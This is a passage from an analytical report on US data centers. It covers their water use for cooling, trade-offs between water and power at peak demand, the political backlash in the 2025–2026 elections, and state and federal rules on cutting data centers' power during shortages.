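water usage effectiveness (WUE) = liters of water the site uses ÷ kilowatt-hours its computers use

Some companies count all the water they take in, while others count only the water they consume, most of which evaporates (Masanet 2026, *Estimating data center water use*). The figures below are for water consumed.

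Suppose a site's computers draw a steady 100 MW, or 876 million kilowatt-hours a year. With a PUE of 1.2, the whole site draws 120 MW. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates an average WUE of 0.55 liters per kilowatt-hour of computer use for the largest US technology companies. At that rate, the site would consume about 482 million liters (127 million gallons) a year, or about 350,000 gallons a day.

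WUE ranges from 0.10 to 1.36 among the five companies in the average. The average also does not show how much water a site needs on its hottest day. Evaporating about 1.5 liters of water removes a kilowatt-hour of heat, so removing all the heat from these computers by evaporation would take about 950,000 gallons a day.

Water systems, like grids, have to be large enough for peak demand. A site that evaporates water only in hot weather might average 95,000 gallons a day over the year and report a WUE of about 0.15, which sounds very good, but the local water system would have to supply ten times that average on the hottest day. Han and colleagues found that data centers' peak use is often six times their average and sometimes more than ten times.

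### The trade-off on a hot afternoon

An evaporative system sprays water into moving air, and the evaporating water carries heat away. A dry cooler blows outdoor air over pipes of warm liquid. It uses almost no water but works poorly when the air is hot. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) notes that a fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed, so doubling the speed takes eight times the power.

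Researchers give very different figures for how much electricity evaporative cooling saves. Han and colleagues quote a claim that it cuts electricity demand at a technology company's new Louisiana campuses by 25% to 35% at the summer peak. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) gives the same range but applies it only to the power used for cooling. *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (2026) says evaporation lowers peak hourly PUE by roughly 10% to 30%.

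The table applies these figures to the 100 MW example, on the assumption that the site draws 120 MW with evaporative cooling and that all power not used by the computers goes to cooling.

| What evaporation reduces | Site's demand with dry cooling | Extra demand |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling power by 30% | 129 MW | 9 MW |
| PUE by 10% | 133 MW | 13 MW |
| PUE by 30% | 171 MW | 51 MW |

The low end seems more likely for a new site. The first row matches the earlier chiller example, in which a heat wave raised cooling power from 20% to about 29% of the power the computers use. Even 9 MW is enough for more than 2,000 homes running air conditioning. A town that refuses a data center water for evaporative cooling may therefore make a summer power shortage slightly worse.

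New liquid-cooled AI chips may reduce the trade-off because they can run with coolant as warm as 45°C (113°F). As a rule of thumb, Masanet says, a dry cooler can bring the liquid to within 5°C of the outdoor temperature, so it could cool the chips by itself until the air reached 40°C (104°F). Most places are cooler than that nearly all the time. In Phoenix, though, a heat wave can reach 45°C, and a data center there would then need chillers or water.

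Developers often describe such systems as "closed-loop" because the same liquid circulates through the computers. The site may still evaporate water outdoors to cool that liquid. Sites that don't evaporate water need very little of it. Masanet estimates that filling one main cooling loop at a 100 MW site takes no more water than three to eight American homes use indoors in a year.

### Water used at power plants

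Dry cooling can also shift water use from the data center to the power plants that supply it. A site's total water use for each kilowatt-hour of computing is

total = WUE + PUE × w

where w is the water that power plants consume per kilowatt-hour. Suppose a site has a WUE of 0.55 and a PUE of 1.2 with evaporative cooling, and a WUE of zero and a PUE of 1.5 with dry cooling. Dry cooling saves water overall only if w is below about 1.8 liters. A modern gas plant with cooling towers uses less than 1 liter and wind farms almost none, but a coal or nuclear plant with towers may use about 2.5.

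The location of the power plant matters as well as the total amount of water used. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) tested dry cooling at a PUE of 1.5 in the main US data center markets. Dry cooling saved water overall in many of them, but in some it put more pressure on scarce supplies because the extra electricity came from regions already short of water.

*Water & Data Centers* (Water Foundation, 2026) reports that US data centers directly consume 17 to 19 billion gallons of water a year, and cites one analysis that put the water used to generate their electricity at 211 billion gallons in 2023. The larger figure is much less certain. It works out to about 4.5 liters per kilowatt-hour, near the top of Masanet's range for fuel-burning and nuclear plants, probably because it includes evaporation from reservoirs behind dams. Estimates of the water consumed per kilowatt-hour of US hydropower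 are either 4 or 84 liters, depending on how analysts count that evaporation.

### Using water only when power is short

A data center can have both evaporative and dry cooling. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* reports that in a two-year trial at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, a hybrid system reduced a data center's WUE from 1.27 to 0.70 without raising its energy use. A hybrid site could use evaporative cooling during a power shortage and switch to dry cooling when water is short. *Maximizing Compute Capacity* proposes interruptible water contracts for this purpose, similar to the interruptible power contracts some utilities already offer.

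This works well when the two shortages come at different times. If a drought and a heat wave arrive together, as they did in Sichuan, the site has to worsen one shortage or the other unless it computes less. A tank can supply enough water for an evening, since four hours of full evaporative cooling in the 100 MW example would take about 160,000 gallons, but a month would take more than 28 million gallons.

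### Uruguay and Virginia

Google originally planned a data center near Montevideo, Uruguay, that would have used 7.6 million liters (2 million gallons) of water a day. In 2023, during the country's worst drought in decades, the capital's main reservoir nearly ran dry. The state water company added salty water from the Río de la Plata estuary to the public supply, and many families bought bottled water to drink. Residents protested against the data center, although it had not been built and so had not contributed to the shortage. Google switched to a smaller, air-cooled design and announced in 2024 that construction had started. The new design avoids most of the conflict over water, but air cooling generally needs more electricity than water cooling.

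About a third of Virginia was in extreme drought around the start of summer 2026, and local officials said that data centers faced the same water restrictions as everyone else, according to Henrico Citizen's *Amid statewide drought conditions, data centers face same restrictions*. Mandatory limits mainly target nonessential uses such as watering lawns and filling pools, so a data center could probably comply by turning off its sprinklers, without changing how it cools its computers.

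On August 31, mandatory water limits applied to systems serving 52,929 Virginians, or 0.7% of the population on community systems, and voluntary limits covered another 3 million, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *2026 Drought Dashboard* (2026). The Washington region, which includes northern Virginia's data centers, declared a drought watch in June. It has not reached the next stage since it adopted its drought plan in 2000, according to the Town of Leesburg's *Drought Watch*. The drought therefore doesn't show how officials would act if the system couldn't supply enough water for both homes and data centers.

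Google expects to begin taking water for a data center near Roanoke in 2028. The local authority, which has 69,000 customers, would let it use up to 8 million gallons a day, as much as about 58,000 average American homes use indoors. According to a county record quoted by Han and colleagues, expanding a Virginia project from 2 million to 8 million gallons a day "will limit the water supply available" to the authority's service area.

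Water supplies are limited in other places even without a drought emergency. When a developer asked Newton County, Georgia, for 6 million gallons a day, a representative of its water authority said, "we just don't have the water." A data center in Indiana may have to wait until 2031 to run at full capacity because the 8 million gallons a day it needs depend on a new supply project.

### Small nationally, large locally

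Farms use far more water than data centers. The US Geological Survey estimated that irrigation took about 118 billion gallons a day in 2015. If US data centers consume 18 billion gallons a year on site and evaporate three quarters of what they withdraw, they withdraw 24 billion gallons a year, which irrigation takes in about five hours. The federal government is reducing water use in California, Arizona and Nevada by 1.25 million acre-feet (about 407 billion gallons) a year to protect the Colorado River. That reduction is more than 20 times what all US data centers consume on site.

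*Data centers are drinking more water* (Yancey, 2026) reports that Virginia's total water use has fallen even as its data centers use more, mainly because coal plants have closed. This is a fair answer to the claim that data centers are draining the state, but it is weaker evidence that a particular town has enough water. Coal plants often return most of their water to the river, while data centers evaporate most of theirs. Closing a coal plant also doesn't increase the capacity of another town's water treatment plant.

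Data centers get nearly all their water from municipal systems, so their use is better compared with town supply than with farming. Han and colleagues project that, without efficiency gains, data centers could account for 4% to 7% of the water consumed from US public systems by 2030. The burden would be concentrated in a few communities, many of them dry. James (2026) reports in *Most new U.S. AI data centers are being built in drought zones* that two thirds of 809 planned US projects are in areas with water shortages.

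Treated wastewater can meet some of this demand. Loudoun Water, which serves many of northern Virginia's data centers, delivered more than 750 million gallons of it in 2025 for cooling and irrigation, saving an equal amount of drinking water. But Han and colleagues warn that even Loudoun might not have enough water if all its data centers used evaporative cooling in summer.

Officials often don't know how much water data centers use. A Virginia law passed in 2026 strengthens reporting (Virginia DEQ, *New Requirement for Reporting Data Center Water Use*, 2026). In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott has urged regulators to penalize developers that don't disclose their use (Thorsberg, *The Stream, September 15, 2026*, 2026). Han and colleagues recommend that companies also report how much water they use on their peak day, because a town could approve a data center with a modest yearly total and then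 find that the town's pipes can't supply it in a heat wave.

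## Elections, state rules and political risk

Data centers became a major issue in US politics in 2026, mainly because many voters think they raise electricity bills. These voters also elect the governors and legislators who must now decide whose power utilities cut in a shortage, because FERC left most of that decision to the states. Anger over bills has already shaped campaigns, and some towns have stopped projects. But no blackout has yet shown whom voters would blame.

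### Blame for a blackout

PJM shed no load during the July heat waves, so nobody knows how people would react if their homes lost power while a nearby data center stayed on. The closest precedent is the 2021 Texas blackouts, after which several ERCOT board members and the chair of the state's utility commission resigned, and ERCOT's board dismissed its chief executive. Governor Greg Abbott, who had appointed the utility commissioners, won reelection the next year by about 11 points.

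Texans who lost power in 2021 had no obvious company to blame. A household that loses power in 2027 might blame the nearest data center, even if a failed power plant or a fallen line caused the outage.

### What the polls measured

In a September 2025 poll reported by Fortune (2025), 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby. By March 2026, 71% told Gallup they opposed local construction, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The two polls used different questions, so the change between them is uncertain. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, a better guide to the trend, found that opposition to new local data centers rose by 12 percentage points between late winter and summer.

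Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, collected the polls taken around the November midterms. The main results are these:

| Pollster | Date | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | November 2026 | Midterm voters | A data center in their community | 76% opposed |
| CBS News | November 2026 | Midterm voters | A data center in their community | 76% opposed (87% of Democrats, 78% of independents, 62% of Republicans) |
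| NBC News | November 2026 | Midterm voters | AI and data centers as a factor in their vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| AP Voter Poll | November 2026 | Midterm voters | Importance of AI data centers to their vote | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot.ai | October 29, 2026 | 1,952 registered voters | The most important issue in their vote | 3% chose data centers |
| University of Houston | 2026 | Texas voters | Effect of a new local data center on their electric bill | 76% expected an increase |

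NBC and CBS have long shared a single exit poll, so their matching 76% figures probably come from the same data. The AP survey is separate and also found about three quarters opposed.

In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters were more opposed to data centers closer to home. They split 40% to 40% on data centers across the country, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town.

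TrueDot, whose survey OpenAI paid for, also tested how much the wording of a question matters. It split its sample at random and asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% reported any influence.

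With about 976 people in each half, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 4 or 5 points. OpenAI, the sponsor, had an interest in a low number, but the random split makes it hard to attribute a 24-point gap to that interest. In the NBC question, as in TrueDot's first version, people rate a factor they might not have thought of themselves, so the 56% result probably overstates its influence.

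Higher electricity costs were the most common worry in TrueDot's survey, at 23%, ahead of harms from AI and strain on the grid, both at 15%, and water use, at 13%. These polls show that people dislike data centers and expect to pay for them. They are poor evidence of what voters want in a shortage, because none of the questions was about who should lose power first.

### The 2025 elections

Democrats who promised lower utility bills won elections in three states in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Election Shocks Underscore Power Bills as New Political Risk* (2025). They won the governorships of New Jersey and Virginia and two seats on the commission that regulates Georgia's utilities.

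In Virginia, Abigail Spanberger's platform included making data centers pay their fair share for power. Quartz reported that John McAuliff, a Democrat who won a seat in the state's House of Delegates by less than two points, attributed his victory partly to a focus on utility costs. His explanation is weak evidence of why people voted as they did, even though he knows the district well.

SEJ's *Voter Anger At High Electric Bills And Data Centers* carries an Associated Press report that voters in New Jersey and Virginia named economic concerns as their top issue. That category includes rent and groceries, so it doesn't measure concern about electricity alone. Fortune noted at the time that no exit poll had shown whether people had data centers in mind when they voted.

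Georgia provides the best evidence that power bills changed votes. Two Democratic challengers beat sitting members of the commission that approves electricity rates with more than 62% of the vote, according to State of AI, an annual review of the industry. The campaigns were mostly about rates and data center demand. But no governor or senator was on the ballot, and local elections in Atlanta and other cities may have brought out more Democrats than usual. The margin therefore probably overstates how many people switched sides over their bills.

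### The November 2026 midterms

According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), Democrats won 256 House and 55 Senate seats. The law firm called AI a newly prominent issue and reported that candidates of both parties had campaigned on utility bills that voters linked to data centers.

Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with ads about holding technology companies to account, and estimated spending on them at about $60 million. It found only two ads mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. The group, which campaigns against large technology companies, argues that the ads must have helped because campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast them. Testing shows that strategists expected the ads to work, but strategists can be wrong. The themes the group lists include living costs, corruption and pauses on construction,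 but not the order in which customers lose power.

In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after running ads that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Abbott after promising to halt approvals of new data centers. Abbott had already ordered a pause on new connections in August, so both candidates had backed limits on data centers.

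Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that data centers did hurt Republicans, citing the exit polls and President Donald Trump's praise for data centers. But the article also reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It attributes this to Republican candidates turning against data centers too, which left Democrats less to attack. Another possibility is that campaigns spent most on these ads in close races, where any Democrat would have had a smaller margin. Either way, the comparison can't show that the ads lost votes.

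Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. This is compatible with WilmerHale's account, because an issue can be prominent without deciding many votes. The rest of NBC's exit poll supports Hashim, since voters were far more likely to cite government corruption (90%) and the cost of living (89%) than AI as crucial or major factors.

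CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats, but Republicans who opposed them still mostly voted Republican. So many people opposed data centers without changing their vote. To show that electricity bills changed votes, a pollster would have to follow the same people through the campaign or compare very similar districts.

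Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters in a Hart Research exit poll, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The environmental group Climate Power released the result and has an interest in it. Even if the figure is accurate, voters who prefer a party's position on data centers can still vote for that party for other reasons.

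### Local votes against data centers

The evidence is much stronger where people voted directly on data centers. Lundry tracked 47 local measures in 10 states, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, usually by a wide margin. Earlier totals were lower because some places were still counting votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters chose to overturn four rezonings for data centers, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months before.

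Support for restrictions averaged 81% in advisory votes on whether people wanted data centers, but only 51% for procedural rules that did not refer to data centers.

About 260,000 people voted on these measures, mostly in places where a proposal or campaign had already prompted opposition. The results are good evidence of how a town will vote on a nearby data center, but weaker evidence about the country as a whole. Voters also did not have to accept a higher bill or an outage in exchange for their choice.

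TrueDot's survey might still be useful to officials. In it, 28% said that politicians who weren't listening had affected their vote, compared with 23% who said the data centers themselves had.

### Forecasts of a construction halt

Local pauses had delayed few large projects by October, but after the election analysts predicted much more disruption. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data center capacity. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports an estimate by the energy analytics firm Orennia that 191 GW of planned capacity faces new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

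Much of that capacity might never have been built anyway. If developers abandon 80% to 90% of proposed data centers, as some experts expect, they would have built only 19 to 38 GW of the 191 GW even without any backlash. That is still a lot of demand, but 191 GW is a poor estimate of how much the election will stop.

The pauses may also be short. Jonathan Davidson, a lawyer at WilmerHale, expects some governments to replace broad moratoria with rules that allow projects under certain conditions, according to the firm's *Data Centers and the 2026 Midterms* (2026).

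A halt could leave customers paying for power plants and lines that utilities had started building for canceled projects. FERC commissioner David LaCerte drew the opposite conclusion from voters' anger, arguing that the only way to solve the affordability problem was "building more things" (Howland (2026), in *FERC's LaCerte weighs in on midterms, PJM and utility monopolies*). He is probably right about the long run, but new plants and lines cost money before they relieve a shortage, and a governor who promised lower bills may face voters again before the construction is finished.

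### The federal government's two aims

The Trump administration wants companies to build AI data centers quickly and also wants to protect households from the cost. In January 2026, Trump wrote that data centers must "pay their own way". OPB's *As electricity costs rise* (2026) reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright nonetheless said data centers don't inflate electricity bills, a claim that consumer advocates and independent analysts dispute.

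The Ratepayer Protection Pledge is the administration's main attempt to combine the two aims. If the companies that signed it pay the full cost of their generation, as they promised, households should avoid much of the expense. But a data center can often open before a new power plant does, so the aims conflict in the years between.

The pledge is voluntary, so a utility commission can't enforce it unless a company has put the same promise in a contract or accepted it as a condition of service. It may still have some legal weight. The law firm WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that the commitments match what the companies tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

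In October 2026, the Energy Department addressed costs in a FERC filing that Howland (2026) called rare in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*. The department argued that continuously tracking whether projects open, shrink or fall through can help "assign costs for new generation to the customers responsible for those investments". This goes further than Wright's earlier remarks because the department accepts that data centers can leave other customers with costs.

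Suppose PJM buys 1,000 MW of new capacity for ten 100 MW data centers at the backstop's maximum price of about $203,000 per megawatt a year. If developers cancel four of the data centers, 400 MW of that capacity, costing about $81 million a year, would lose its intended customers. Tracking the projects would reveal the problem early, but to make the developers pay, PJM or the utilities would also need contracts or collateral from before the cancellation.

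The filing is advice, and FERC does not have to follow it. The main federal and state measures have very different legal force:

| Measure | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Companies' promise to provide and pay for generation | Voluntary |
| Energy Department's October filing | Tracking projects and assigning costs | Advice to FERC |
| Federal emergency orders | Backup generation at data centers in PJM | Binding, but only while an order is in force |
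| PJM's registry of large loads | Location, demand and backup generation | In effect since October 12 |
| Texas's S.B. 6 | Curtailment of certain large customers | Law, with some detailed rules unfinished |
| Model rules from Virginia's regulator and the data center industry | Curtailment after demand response | Draft due February 1, 2027 |

Members of Congress had proposed more than a dozen bills on data centers' power costs by June, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Data Center Power Costs Push Lawmakers to Search for Solutions* (2026). WilmerHale describes four of them. The Ratepayer Protection Act, the GRID Act and the Power for the People Act deal with who pays. The POWER Up Act would give federal regulators more authority over connecting large customers to the transmission grid. As the firm describes them, none of the four would set the order in which customers' power is cut during a shortage.

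Any bill that has not passed by early January will expire with the current Congress and have to be reintroduced. In *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), Morrison Foerster expects data centers to feature prominently in the next Congress's investigations. Hearings could reveal what utilities plan to do in an emergency, but hearings alone can't change those plans.

### Who has to act in PJM's region

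A state that wants data centers to leave the grid before households when power is short needs elected officials, regulators and utilities to agree. Legislators may have to give the utility commission authority over curtailment. The commission then has to approve rules or terms of service, and the utilities have to write switching plans and install equipment. Governors sign the bills and in many states appoint the commissioners, although in Virginia the legislature elects them.

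No governor, legislature or commission in PJM's region appears to have published a detailed curtailment rule between FERC's decision on October 9 and early December. Allsup reports that many of the officials who will have to write one campaigned on affordability and limits for data centers. Those promises don't settle when a utility should disconnect data centers or which ones to exempt. The model rules that Virginia's regulator and the industry agreed in June to draft are still the most developed plan.

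Virginia's 2027 legislative session begins in mid-January and, as usual in odd-numbered years, should last about six and a half weeks. A draft delivered on February 1 would reach legislators when the session was almost half over, which may be too late for a new law that year. The commission might be able to approve some terms without a new law. The first delivery year for which PJM failed to buy enough capacity begins on June 1.

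A state can protect its own residents from rotating outages even if other states do nothing. Suppose PJM orders utilities in two states to shed 500 MW each. One state requires utilities to cut power to data centers first and has 500 MW of data center load available to cut, so no homes there lose power. The other has no such rule, and its utility blacks out about 125,000 homes at a time.

Cuts made earlier in an emergency would benefit both states. If the first state's data centers left the grid during a level 1 alert, they would free up power for the whole region, within the limits of the transmission lines. The second state would share that benefit while promising developers uninterrupted service. A state acting alone therefore has more reason to adopt a late curtailment rule than an early one.

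### Emergency orders as a habit

In 2026, PJM fairly routinely requested emergency orders giving it authority over data centers' backup generators, and the Energy Department granted them. PJM has not announced using that authority.

The orders' clear advantage is speed, but each one depends on the energy secretary's judgment at the time, and a different secretary could refuse or attach new conditions. A data center's owner can't predict a year ahead how often an order will apply, and people living near the generators have little chance to object before an order takes effect.

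Frequent orders could also weaken the pressure for permanent rules, because legislators can assume that the federal government will step in. This is still only a forecast, since states have had less than two months to act since FERC's ruling, too little time to blame their inaction on the orders.

### Whether to write the order down

The case for putting the order of curtailment in writing is that officials have to decide whose power to cut first anyway. If they decide in public before a shortage, households can learn what protection they have, and developers can install generators or negotiate a lower price. After an outage, a commission could point to a rule it had debated and approved. Without such a rule, nobody outside a utility like Dominion can tell what the utility would do in a shortage.

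A written order also gives companies something specific to lobby against. Suppose a rule had required a 100 MW data center to disconnect from the grid for seven and a half hours on each of the nine days through mid-October when PJM called on demand response. At the values used earlier for lost computing and for running generators, the rule would have cost a site without generators about $11.8 million and a site with them about $2.7 million, enough to make it worth paying lobbyists to seek an exemption. A household that would pay $20 to avoid an hour's outage has much less reason to follow a commission's proceedings.

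The industry has had mixed success in influencing state rules. In Texas, developers lobbied for a general right to 24 hours' notice but did not get it. In Virginia, the head of the industry's trade group is drafting the model rules with the chair of the commission that could adopt them. The industry can contribute its knowledge of how its equipment works, but no representative of households has an equal part in the drafting.

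Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that well-funded groups favoring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into election victories. But the industry can still get exemptions from utility commissions, because few voters follow how those commissions write their rules.

Without a written rule, a large customer can still lobby its utility in private. A written rule at least makes each exemption visible. It would lower the political risk most if the commission published every exemption with the reason for it and reviewed the list after each emergency. If exemptions grew until only a few data centers were still subject to cuts, the protection officials had promised households would fail the first time they needed it, and voters would probably be angrier than if there had been no rule.
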